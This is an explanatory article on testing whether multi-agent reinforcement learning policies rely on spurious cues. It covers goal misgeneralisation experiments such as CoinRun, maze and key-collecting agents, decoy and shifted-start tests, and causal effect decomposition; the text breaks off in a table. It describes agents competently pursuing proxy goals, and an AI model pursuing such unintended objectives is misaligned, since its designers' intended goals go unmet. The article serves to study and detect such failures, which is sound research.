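# Testing whether multi-agent reinforcement learning policies rely on spurious cues

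## What is a spurious cue, and why would a team of agents learn one?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is anything that receives information about the environment and chooses actions in it, such as a warehouse robot or one player in a video game. A designer specifies a reward, a number that goes up when something desirable happens, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agents so that they collect more of it. Agents that collect a lot of reward may still be following a spurious cue, a feature that happened to accompany reward in training but has no part in the task. Researchers test for this by changing the feature, leaving the task intact and watching what the agents do.

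### A two-agent navigation task

In a made-up task, two agents, A and B, move on an open five-by-five grid, and one square is the goal. At every time step, each agent observes the whole grid and picks an action: north, south, east, west or stay. If both stand on the goal within ten steps, each receives a reward of 1; otherwise, each receives 0. An episode is one run from the starting squares to the end.

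Over many thousands of training episodes, the algorithm keeps changing each agent's policy, the learned rule that maps the agent's observations to actions. To evaluate the policies, the researchers switch learning off, run them on new episodes and average the rewards. A and B share one reward, so the task is cooperative. In a game of chase, one agent would gain what the other loses.

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes the usual formal model of the cooperative case, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. The model specifies the agents, the possible states, the actions, the observations, the shared reward and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. It also includes an initial-state distribution, $b_0$, which sets how often each starting state occurs, and many spurious cues enter through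 this distribution. The training distribution is the range of situations the agents meet while learning, and how often they meet each one. A situation that is very rare or absent in training is out-of-distribution.

A co-player is any other agent in the environment, teammate or opponent, learned or scripted (following a fixed program). Much of the evidence on spurious cues comes from experiments in which only one agent learns, either alone or with scripted co-players. These results may not hold for a team in which every agent learns, so each experiment below has one of three labels: one learner, one learner with scripted players, or several learners.

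### When two rules earn the same reward

Suppose the designer always puts the goal in the middle of the north edge and varies only the starting squares. The agents might learn the rule "go to the goal", which has them find the goal square and walk to it. Or they might learn "go north", which has them walk to the middle of the north edge, whatever is there.

| Episode | A starts | B starts | Goal | Reward, "go to the goal" | Reward, "go north" |
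|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | south-west corner | south-east corner | middle of north edge | 1 | 1 |
| Training 2 | centre | south-east corner | middle of north edge | 1 | 1 |
| Training 3 | middle of east edge | south-west corner | middle of north edge | 1 | 1 |
| Test | middle of west edge | middle of east edge | middle of south edge | 1 | 0 |

Even with ten thousand more training rows like these, the two rules would lead to the same square in every row, so the rewards would not favor one rule over the other. An evaluation on new episodes with the goal still in the north would not distinguish them either.

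Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, point out that two settings of a network's parameters can both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training finds depends on the model's built-in biases and on chance, including its random starting values. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give some reason to expect the wrong one. They expect an agent that learns a substitute for the intended goal to learn one that is easier, for instance because it uses simpler features. "Go north" is such a substitute, since an agent can follow it without recognising the goal. In their single-agent CoinRun experiment, an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level ran to the end and generally ignored a coin placed elsewhere.

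A spurious cue is a feature that was correlated with reward or good actions in training but does not determine them in the task as intended. If the designer had wanted the agents to assemble in the north, the same feature would define the task and would not be spurious. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the subject across machine learning, reports that researchers mostly use the terms informally. The most formal definition it found, by Ye and colleagues, calls a correlation spurious when it links a non-predictive input feature to the target. A correlation of any strength can be spurious, and the one in the table is perfect.

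Causal language makes the difference sharper. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a self-driving car (one learner) that trains in sunny California and comes to associate blue sky with safe acceleration, then has to drive under the clouds of Seattle. The sky changes; road geometry and vehicle dynamics do not. They call a description $\phi(S)$ of the state invariant if it predicts reward equally well in any two environments $e$ and $e'$:

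$$P_e(R \mid \phi(S), A) = P_{e'}(R \mid \phi(S), A)$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $A$ is the action. In the navigation task, "both agents are on the goal square" passes this check because reward follows in every row of the table. "Both agents are in the middle of the north edge" fails because reward is certain in training and absent in the test.

Reinforcement learning agents can learn spurious cues even though they learn from their own trials, which are experiments and so might be expected to separate causes from coincidences. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), another survey, raises this objection and answers it with the example of a recommendation system. If the items that users click on in training always come with clickbait wording, the system may learn to favour the wording. Similarly, A and B can experiment freely with their own moves on the grid and correctly learn that walking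 north brings reward, but they can't move the goal to test whether walking north still brings reward when the goal is elsewhere.

### Cues that other agents supply

A lone learner can pick up the position of a goal or the colour of the sky. Co-players add further candidates.

- A co-player's position. If A reliably walks to the goal, B can earn full reward by going wherever A goes. In the video game Pong (one learner with a scripted opponent), the opponent's program constantly follows the ball, so its paddle gives away the ball's height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that agents can learn to place their own paddle by the opponent's paddle instead of by the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) adds that altering the game is the only way to expose such reliance explicitly.
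- A partner's route. B may learn to keep to the east side because A always comes up the west side, and the two then collide as soon as A takes another path.
- The time step. If every episode unfolds alike, "north for four steps, then stay" may do as well as any rule that uses the positions on the grid.
- Agent identity. Many systems tell each agent its own number, and a policy can attach a fixed role to the number. *SMACv2* (2022) describes policies (several learners) that received only this number and the time step. They did well on a range of scenarios in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, a benchmark in which each agent commands one unit in a battle, although overall they were significantly worse than policies with normal observations.
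- Fixed formations. SMAC gives each map the same unit types and starting positions every time, whereas its successor SMACv2 randomises both, as *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Where the formation never changes, a manoeuvre that suits it can pass for a general skill.

### Why learning together creates new correlations

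The designer put the goal in the north, but A learned to be on the west side without anyone designing it that way. B then learned while A was consistently on that side.

Amato's account of independent Q-learning, one of the simplest multi-agent methods, shows the mechanism. Each agent $i$ estimates a value $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, the reward to expect after taking action $a_i$ given its own history of actions and observations $h_i$. The agent treats everybody else as part of the environment. But the reward depends on what everybody does, so the estimate averages over the co-players' behaviour, with weights

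$$\hat{P}(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{h} \mid h_i, a_i)$$

which is how often the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ and the joint history $\mathbf{h}$ actually occurred in training when agent $i$ took that action. B's value for "east" therefore has A's habits baked into it. Put a different A on the grid and the value is out of date, though no rule of the task has changed.

The weights also drift during training, because A is learning too. Early on A wanders, and its position is worthless as a guide to the goal. Once A has become competent its position is an excellent guide, so a cue has come into existence that was not there at the start. (An agent's own settled behaviour can likewise help to create a spurious correlation, which *Bad Habits* (2023) calls policy confounding.)

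Cooperation makes the problem worse in one respect, by reducing the variety of play. In a game with opposed rewards, each player gains by exploiting the other's habits, which keeps the play varied. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, point out that cooperating partners have no such pressure, because once they find an arrangement that works, neither gains by trying another alone. The alternatives then drop out of the training data.

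Jha and colleagues studied this with the Dual Destination game, a task with several learners that is much like the one above. A red and a blue agent start on opposite sides of an open grid and must enter two different green squares. "Red up, blue down" works, and so does the reverse. When the researchers paired agents from separate training runs, the agents failed to coordinate, even on the layout they had all trained on. Agents that had trained with a pool of partners did better with new partners on that layout, but failed once the starting and goal squares moved. A third group had trained with randomised starts and goals that excluded the original layout. On that layout, it scored a normalised reward of 0.931 with new partners; a perfect responder would get 0.955. Jha and colleagues hypothesise that the failing agents had learned something like "red up, blue down". The scores are consistent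 with this hypothesis but don't prove it.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) measured this effect in Laser Tag, a multi-agent grid game. On one map, pairs that had learned together scored 30.44 on average, while pairs mixed from separate runs scored 20.03, about a third less. There was no such gap in two other games, where the players hardly needed to coordinate.

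The learning algorithm also matters. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tested teams with several learners in a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked. Teams trained with MAPPO, a standard method, scored 18.49 with their original partners and 2.99 with ten unfamiliar ones. Training also raised their collision rate with the unfamiliar partners by 18 percentage points. Agents trained with Disco103, a machine-discovered learning rule, scored 2.81 with their original partners and 9.96 with the unfamiliar ones.

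All these experiments show that the agents depend on a partner, but not which feature of the partner they depend on. Two agents can score very badly together because their conventions clash, even if both conventions are sensible and neither agent has mistaken the goal.

### Two ways to fail

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a foraging task in which two learning agents must reach the same one of two goal squares and stay there. Agents trained on one fixed arrangement, whether with copies of themselves or with a pool of partners, did well in familiar conditions but failed when the goals were in new places. The scores don't show whether these agents went to the old goal squares or wandered aimlessly, which is an important distinction.

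If the agents wander aimlessly, that is a capability failure, because they no longer act competently towards anything. Shah and colleagues gave a clear example in a three-dimensional world with one learner and a scripted partner. When they flipped the learner's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. If the agents go to the old goal squares, the failure may be goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent still acts competently but towards something other than the intended goal. The same learner did this when it kept following a partner that had become misleading.

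Shah and colleagues set three conditions for goal misgeneralisation in the test setting:

1. The agent is able to do the intended task.
2. Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Here, an agent provisionally counts as "able" if it would need only a little further training to become good at the task, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is "consistent with a goal" if an observer can view what it does, before any further training, as pursuing that goal well. Neither condition requires the agent to represent a goal internally or want anything. On the grid, agents that walk straight to the north edge while the goal lies in the south meet the second and third conditions. To check the first, a researcher could train them for a few episodes with southern goals and see whether they adapt much faster than untrained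 agents.

Definitions differ on the first condition. Langosco and colleagues require low reward in the test and paths that look more like those of an agent pursuing some reward than those of an arbitrary, unoptimised policy. In symbols, $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$ must hold on average for the paths $\tau$ that the agent takes. Suppose the southern goal lay behind a door that A and B had never learned to open. Their brisk walk north could satisfy this definition, but not the stricter one, because the agents could not have done the intended task. The stricter definition suits tests for spurious cues, which are meant to detect agents that use their skill towards the wrong goal, not agents that lack the skill for the intended one. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the core of the looser definition, describing the failure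 as competent pursuit of unintended goals on unfamiliar inputs.

In a team, the shared reward doesn't show which agent went wrong, a complication that neither definition addresses. If A walks to the southern goal and B walks north, both receive 0, though only B has made a mistake. If B has learned to follow A, its reliance on A stays hidden until A makes a mistake or someone replaces A. Testers therefore need to examine each agent's path along with the shared reward.

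### Three families of test

A cue-breaking test is an evaluation that changes a suspected cue while keeping the task solvable and its intended goal the same. Decoy tests include something that looks like what the agents were rewarded for pursuing but no longer leads to reward, such as the north edge after the goal has moved south. Shifted starts begin an episode from positions or other conditions that were unusual in training, for example with A already north of the goal. Planted biases are correlations or distortions that the experimenter deliberately adds to the environment to find out whether the agents come to rely on them. For example, the experimenter might place the goal in the north in nine out of ten training episodes.

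"Decoy objective" is a convenient name for the object, place or guide in a decoy test, but it is not a standard term in this literature. Langosco and colleagues use "proxy", and they use "behavioral objective" for the objective an agent appears to optimise. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) similarly uses "proxy goal" for a goal that encourages much the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not in new environments.

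## How is a test for reliance on a cue designed?

Success in training can't show whether an agent follows the cue or the goal. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with agents that each learned alone in a T-shaped maze. A reward pill lay at the end of the left or right arm, and the floor was either grass or sand. One agent trained only in mazes where each floor type went with one side, and another trained with all four combinations of floor and side. In mazes with the first agent's usual pairing, both agents found the pill about 99% of the time.

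The researchers then chose the side of the pill at random, regardless of the floor. The broadly trained agent still found the pill an estimated 99.6% of the time. The narrowly trained agent chose an arm based almost entirely on the floor, so it found a left-hand pill 53.6% of the time and a right-hand pill 47.3% of the time, close to chance.

The notation for such an experiment is $do(\cdot)$, which means that the tester sets a variable instead of waiting for it to take a value. When the tester puts the pill on the left, the chance that the agent goes left is

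$$P(\text{left} \mid do(\text{pill left})) = P(\text{grass})\,P(\text{left} \mid \text{grass, pill left}) + P(\text{sand})\,P(\text{left} \mid \text{sand, pill left})$$

The test weights each floor by how often it occurs overall, whereas in the training mazes only one floor ever appears with a left-hand pill. An agent that follows the floor is correct on one floor and wrong on the other, so it succeeds about half the time if the two floors are equally common.

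### The procedure

The same logic works for other suspected cues:

1. State the suspected cue, the intended goal, and what a policy that relies on the cue would do if the cue changed. For agents A and B on the five-by-five grid, the cue is the north edge, and the prediction is that they will walk north even when the goal is in the south.
2. Change the cue and nothing else. If the goal moves and the episodes also get shorter, either change could explain a drop in success.
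3. Make sure that the agents can still solve the task from what they observe.
4. Run many episodes under training conditions and many with the changed cue. Record the agents' paths as well as their rewards.
5. Run as many episodes with a matched shift, which is a change that is equally unfamiliar to the agents but leaves the cue intact.

The change can also come partway through an episode. In another maze (one learner), Déletang and colleagues showed agents a floor tile at the entrance that indicated the side of the reward, then pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway along the corridor. An agent with internal memory still reached the correct end 99.6% of the time. An agent without memory had been using its own position as a reminder, so its success rate fell from about 98% without interference to 10.7% when pushed from one side and 0.4% when pushed from the other.

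### An invented example with numbers

Suppose the grid also contains a lamp, always in the middle of the west edge, which does not affect the reward. The goal has always been in the middle of the north edge. After training, the researchers run A and B for 1,000 episodes in each of three conditions. All the numbers here are made up.

| Condition | Goal | Lamp | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | north edge | west edge | 95% |
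| Matched shift | north edge | east edge | 90% |
| Changed cue | south edge | west edge | 20% |

Both changes move one object four squares, to a place where the agents have never seen it. Moving the lamp costs 5 points, and moving the goal costs 75. The estimated effect of the cue is the difference:

$$(95 - 20) - (95 - 90) = 90 - 20 = 70 \text{ points}$$

Without the matched shift, the researchers would have attributed the full 75-point drop to the cue. That error would be much larger if success had fallen to 30% when only the lamp moved, because the cue would then account for only 10 points, and the main finding would be that almost any change lowers these agents' success.

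The subtraction assumes that unfamiliarity does equal harm in both conditions, which is doubtful because the agents presumably respond more to the goal than to a lamp. Testing several matched shifts, including some that change things the agents need to observe, such as their starting squares, would make the estimate more believable.

Next, the researchers look at the agents' paths. Suppose both agents finished on the old goal square in 720 of the 800 failed episodes. If each agent independently finished on one of the 25 squares at random, both would finish there in about one in 625 episodes. A and B are therefore going to the old goal square competently, which points to goal misgeneralisation. If they had finished there no more often than anywhere else, this would look like a capability failure.

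The researchers also need to know that the southern goal is reachable. On an empty five-by-five grid, the longest walk to it takes six moves, and an episode allows ten. To check this in practice, they train a copy of the pair with southern goals, and it succeeds in 94% of episodes. The retrained pair may only have learned to go south, but they need it only to show that the new conditions aren't much harder than the old ones.

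With 1,000 episodes per condition, the 95% margin of error on the 70 points is about 3 points either way. That margin covers only chance variation between episodes of one trained pair, and another pair might have learned a different rule, so the researchers need to repeat the test with several pairs, each trained from a different random start. They can also measure how much the action probabilities change when they replace one part of an observation (counterfactual policy divergence). Even a well-controlled result of 70 points would not show whether the policies represent any goal internally.

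### Making sure the task can still be solved

In more complex environments, testers can make a task impossible by accident. In *TOYBOX*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) rebuilt three Atari games so that researchers could pause a game, edit its state and let a trained agent carry on. In one of them, Breakout, a single agent bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. When the researchers launched the ball at 72 different angles, the agent coped with many of them, although its scores varied a lot. It scored nothing when the ball started out horizontally. No player could have scored from those launches, because the game has no gravity and the ball bounces from side to side forever, so it would have been a mistake to count them as failures of the agent.

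An agent with broader training can serve as a reference. Déletang and colleagues used one in their pick-up room, a single-agent environment consisting of a square room with one reward. They compared two agents that had trained from random starting positions, one with the reward appearing anywhere in the room and the other with it appearing only in the southern quadrant. In each test, the researchers drew a starting state, moved the reward to an arbitrary place, let the agent act and recorded whether it collected the reward. They repeated this 1,000 times for each agent and estimated the probability of success for each quadrant.

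| Where the reward was | Trained on the whole room | Trained on the south only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, no intervention | 0.988 | 0.965 |
| South | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| West | 0.988 | 0.711 |
| East | 0.987 | 0.507 |
| North | 0.985 | 0.230 |

The two agents score almost the same on the ordinary test, which used only southern rewards, but they differ more in the other rows. The broadly trained agent succeeds everywhere, so unreachable rewards can't explain the low scores in the right-hand column. Déletang and colleagues note that performance falls with distance from the south, which suggests that the narrowly trained agent generalised a little. However, distance alone wouldn't predict the gap between east and west, and the estimates have no confidence intervals.

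The pick-up test has no matched shift and records only whether the agent collected the reward, so the result of 0.230 could come from an agent that walked south and stayed there or from one that got lost. The researchers divided the room into four quadrants because averaging over them would have hidden where the agent fails.

A tester who has no broadly trained agent for comparison can compare the policy with policies trained without certain features, as Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) did in *ReCCoVER*. They trained one network while hiding different features in different episodes, so that it learned a separate policy for each set of visible features. At important moments, they changed one feature, ran all the policies for a few steps and compared the rewards. If the original policy fails and a restricted one does well, the task was still solvable, and the original probably relied on something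 that the restricted policy could not observe. If every policy fails, the change may have made the task impossible.

The researchers tried this in a small traffic world (one learner with a scripted player), where the agent drives behind another vehicle towards a traffic light. To create a case with a known answer, they scrambled the colour of the light during training so that the policy relied on the vehicle in front. When that vehicle ran a red light, the policy followed it, while a restricted policy that could observe the light but not the vehicle's current action stopped. In a taxi task (one learner), they made a policy that used a description of the passenger as a stand-in for the destination. The procedure flagged 4 of 16 important moments, the four in which the taxi was about to drop the passenger off. A useful test must detect reliance that was deliberately built in, but doing so doesn't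 prove that it would find unknown cues.

Gajcin and Dusparic call the work exploratory. They compared only three or four sets of features per task and examined the flagged situations by hand. If every restricted policy fails, it may also be because none of them learned a good solution. A feature that is misleading at one moment can also be necessary at another. The policy that ignored the other vehicle's action stopped correctly at the light, but it couldn't have driven the whole route, because it needed information about that action to avoid a crash.

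Gajcin and Dusparic's method also measures how unfamiliar a state is. A state that occurred $n$ times in the agent's recorded experience has a novelty score of $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 1 if it never occurred. They tested only changes that led to a score above 0.9, which limited the test to states that had occurred once or never. A tester could use the same score to choose a matched shift that is as unfamiliar as the changed cue. The score is less helpful in large environments, where almost every state is new.

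### Making sure the cue really changed

Tosch and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent had learned to avoid enemies in Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man in which one agent learns and the other players are scripted. Putting an enemy next to the agent is a poor test, because in the version the agent trained on, the enemies follow a lookup table that lists where each one goes next. A moved enemy jumps back to its scripted path on the next step. The agent's score would hardly change, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the agent can handle enemies anywhere.

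Tosch and colleagues therefore replaced the lookup table with three other rules, under which the enemies bounced around the board in a regular pattern, turned at random, or chased the player on sight. They also started the enemies close to the player. The agent did surprisingly well because it used a jump button to get past enemies. When the researchers also disabled jumping, the player died quickly under all three rules.

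Tosch and colleagues took this as evidence that agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies. The results fit that explanation, but the rules changed how close the enemies were as well as how predictable they were. Enemies that followed the lookup table jumped back to their usual places, so the agent never had to deal with enemies that stayed close. Under the other rules, the enemies were both nearby and unpredictable. A better test would start the enemies at the same distance under every rule and check that they stayed where the tester put them.

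### What later experiments kept

These three early studies each used a single learner, so none measured reliance within a team that had trained together. Later researchers kept the main ideas of editing the situation directly and comparing the agent with a reference. In the Dual Destination experiments with several learners, for example, agents trained with randomised starts and goals served as the reference, much as the broadly trained agent did in the pick-up room.

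Later work also accounts for chance more carefully. In Toybox's version of Breakout, one of ten agents trained with the same algorithm scored below 2 on average in every trial, so testing only that agent would have been misleading. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (2024), Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues recommend ten random seeds and an unchanged control group. They run the same trained agents twice with identical seeds and introduce the change halfway through one of the runs. In a deterministic environment, the two runs are the same up to that point, so any later gap comes from the change. They measure that gap with difference-in-differences, which is the subtraction from the lamp example with "before" and "after" replacing the two kinds of shift.

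Fujimoto and colleagues applied this to five agents that had trained together in a power-grid simulation. Replacing one or two of them with agents from another trained team had little effect, but replacing three caused a sharp drop in performance. Replacing just one with an untrained agent was worse than replacing three with trained outsiders. The trained outsiders serve as a matched shift because they are also strangers to the team, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the damage that the untrained agent did.

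### When co-players react to the change

In a team, changing what one agent observes can soon change what the others do. Suppose researchers suspect that agent B follows agent A's position instead of heading for the goal. They alter B's observations so that A appears to be somewhere else, and leave the goal visible. If B relies on A's position, it walks the wrong way. A may then wait for B or get in its way, so the team's success rate depends on both B's reliance on the cue and A's reaction.

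Researchers can separate the direct effect of altering B's observations from the total effect by replaying A's actions. First they run a normal episode and record A's actions. Then they start again from the same state, alter B's observations and make A repeat the recorded actions. The resulting change in success is the direct effect. If A is free to react, the change is the total effect. Another invented example might give these results.

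| B's view of A | A's actions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Free to react | 95% |
| Altered | Replayed from the normal episode | 60% |
| Altered | Free to react | 30% |
| Normal | Replayed from the altered episode | 85% |

The direct effect is a loss of 35 points, and the total effect is a loss of 65. The other 30 points are lost because A reacts to B's strange behaviour. A's reaction could also help, for instance if A fetched B, which would make the total effect smaller than the direct one. As before, the researchers would need a matched shift, such as an equally large change to B's view of the lamp.

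*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the general definitions. Let $Y(x, M)$ be the outcome, where $x$ is 1 if B's view is altered and 0 if it is normal. $M_0$ stands for A's actions when B's view is normal, and $M_1$ for A's actions when it is altered. Then

$$\text{total} = E[Y(1, M_1)] - E[Y(0, M_0)]$$

$$\text{direct} = E[Y(1, M_0)] - E[Y(0, M_0)]$$

$$\text{indirect} = E[Y(1, M_1)] - E[Y(1, M_0)]$$

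Under these definitions, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) presents Judea Pearl's alternative version of the indirect effect, which leaves $x$ at 0 and changes only $M$. In the table, this gives a loss of 10 points (from 95 to 85). Adding the direct effect of 35 gives 45, which is 20 points less than the total effect of 65. The 20-point gap arises because A's odd moves do more harm when B is also misled. Pearl also defined a controlled direct effect, in which the experimenter holds $M$ at a fixed value. For example, the experimenter could make A stand still throughout, which can give a different result from replaying A's normal actions.

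*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) reports the same kind of mismatch in a grid world with two trained agents and a language model that gave them instructions. The effect through the agents' later actions and the effect with those actions kept as recorded did not add up to the total effect. The paper proves that the total equals the effect through the agents' later actions minus the effect of undoing the change in the environment while keeping the agents' new actions.

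The study also applied the formula to a simulated sepsis patient whose treatment had failed. The two agents, a clinician and an AI system, both followed fixed policies. A different choice by the clinician at step 10 would have raised the estimated chance of success to 82%. About 46% of that effect came from how the clinician and the AI system would have acted afterwards, and the rest from the patient's changed condition. The study explains the effects of actions and does not test for cues, but it shows how much of an effect can pass through other agents' responses.

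A drawback of replay is that the partner can no longer respond. In *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023), the clinician's later decisions depend on what the AI system does next, so fixing the AI system's actions also distorts the clinician's. The paper proposes letting both react, recording the clinician's actions, and then calculating the outcome from those actions combined with the AI system's original ones. On the grid, that would mean recording B's moves while A is free to react, then running them alongside A's normal moves.

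Self-driving research shows a more practical problem with replay. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, notes that a simulation with replayed traffic quickly diverges if the tested car does something different from the recording. *SimNet* (2021) compared replayed traffic with simulated traffic that reacts. Both setups have one learner with scripted players, since the other cars either repeat a recording or follow a fixed model. With replay, cars sometimes hit the tested car from behind only because it was going slightly slower than in the recording. Replay also hid a fault in the driving policy, which had learned to wait for the car behind it to move a little before setting off. The car behind always moves on schedule in a replay, so the cue was always present, and the fault showed up only with reactive traffic.

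Reactive co-players aren't always reliable either. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tested models of the traffic around a car that departs from the recording. The learned models caused far fewer collisions than replay, but those trained to imitate recordings still collided much more often when the car did something new. Researchers testing a trained team can use the real co-players instead of modeling them. But if A has never seen B walk the wrong way, B's behavior is out-of-distribution for A too, and part of the total effect may come from A reacting poorly to something unfamiliar.

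## What do agents do when the goal or the guide becomes a decoy?

Agents often keep pursuing a former goal or following a former guide after it has stopped leading to reward, and they do so skilfully. Researchers have set up such tests in three main ways:

- They move the goal and leave its old place as it was, but without the reward.
- They replace the goal with two look-alikes, each of which shares one of its features.
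- They replace a guide that led to reward with one that leads away from it.

In the experiments with moved goals and look-alikes, one agent learned alone. The main experiment with a misleading guide paired one learning agent with a scripted partner.

### When the goal moves and its old place remains

CoinRun is a platform game in which one agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent whose only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The levels varied too much for the agent to memorise a few routes, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agent with the coin in a random place that it could reach. The agent usually still ran to the right-hand end, getting past the enemies and obstacles on the way.

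Such an agent still picks up some coins by running into them, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a player that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Their agent missed it somewhat less often, so the coin may have had a slight influence. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another learning algorithm and ten training runs, testing each trained agent on 1,000 episodes. Their agents scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that they collected coins only by accident.

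These results show that the agent was not heading for the coin, but several other rules would explain its behaviour. It could have learned to move right, or to go to the tall wall that had always stood beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to tell these two rules apart. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

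The researchers ran a similar test in a maze, where the agent is a mouse looking for cheese. In training, the maze layout varied, but the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an early report of these experiments, describes the agent as preferring certain moves, as in CoinRun. The later paper by Langosco and colleagues describes it as heading for a location. The result fits both descriptions, because an agent that favours moving up and right also ends up in that corner.

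Both agents clearly kept their skills, but other cases may be less obvious. Langosco and colleagues tested their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation on paths in a small grid world where any square could be the goal. When the goal had moved and the path led to its old location, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that the agent was goal-directed. When a different start left the agent stuck, the probability was about 0.07. The method requires a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in large environments. The researchers also note that it doesn't naturally fit systems with several agents.

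### When a useful object stops being useful

An object can also become a decoy without moving. In Keys and Chests, a single agent explores a maze, collects keys and uses one key to open each chest. It is rewarded only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless.

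The agent made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally, it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Unless the agent gets stuck like this, collecting extra keys only delays its reward, so the mistake may be hard to see in the final score and is much clearer in the agent's path.

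Langosco and colleagues summarise the agent's apparent objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. In a comment on the 2021 report, a reader called adamShimi suggested instead that the agent collects all the keys and then opens all the chests. Both readings predict the detour but differ on what the agent does once it has every key, so a tester would have to look at that part of the episode.

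Shah and colleagues found a related failure in a grid world with apples, shields and monsters, where one agent learns and the other players are scripted. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it, unless it has a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Each episode starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Some agents trained in episodes of only 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around and shields were valuable.

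In 200-step test episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields. They gathered fewer apples than agents trained in 200-step episodes, but their behaviour lay somewhere between the intended goal and pure shield collecting. Agents trained in 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained in 200-step ones. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random, which is roughly the rate expected from accidental pickups.

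In this experiment, the testers only made the episodes longer. The agents themselves turned the shields into decoys by removing the monsters. In a team, if one agent changes the situation that made an object useful, its teammates may keep pursuing the object.

### When two objects share the old goal's features

In their second maze test, Langosco and colleagues removed location as a cue by training a single agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. They then made it choose between a yellow gem, which matched the line's colour, and a red diagonal line, which matched its shape. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting trials in which the only way to the gem led through the red line. In the 2021 version of the test, the agent trained with a yellow gem and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always followed colour there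 too.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the designer wanted. If the task was to collect lines, the gem was a decoy and the agent chose wrongly, but if the task was to collect yellow things, it chose correctly. The training rewards fit both descriptions, so testers need to state the intended goal before running the test. Otherwise, the test can show which feature the agent prefers but not whether its choice was an error.

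Brown and Young, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured such preferences on a much larger scale, again with one learner at a time. Each agent learned to find an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, in 8-by-8 mazes. The 108 agents had different training histories, with some trained on one goal and others on one goal and then another. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. They did this for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

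The agents' preferences among unfamiliar objects were fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required this. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent, then used the scores to predict the agent's choices in the remaining quarter. In about 90% of those pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

Three patterns stood out:

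- Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. The cross was the most influential feature and black the least.
- Features of the first goal kept their appeal after training on the second, even when the second goal did not share them.
- If both goals shared a feature, that feature gained more appeal, and the new feature of the second goal gained less than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, which they call latent policy gradients, treats an object's value $V$ as the sum of the values of its features. If the agent reaches one of two objects, the probability that it reaches $A$ first is

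$$P(A) = \frac{e^{V(A)}}{e^{V(A)} + e^{V(B)}}$$

Training raises the value of the current goal towards a fixed level $c$ and divides the increase among the goal's features. In a simplified version, which assumes that training runs to completion and that the agent never confuses one feature with another, the value $v_i$ of feature $i$ changes by

$$\Delta v_i = \frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}\,\bigl(c - V(\text{goal})\bigr)$$

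Here $s_i$ is the salience of the feature, or how readily the agent learns to value it. The sum covers only the features of the current goal. As an invented example, suppose $c$ is 5, every shape has a salience of 2, every colour a salience of 1, and all values start at zero.

| Training history | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
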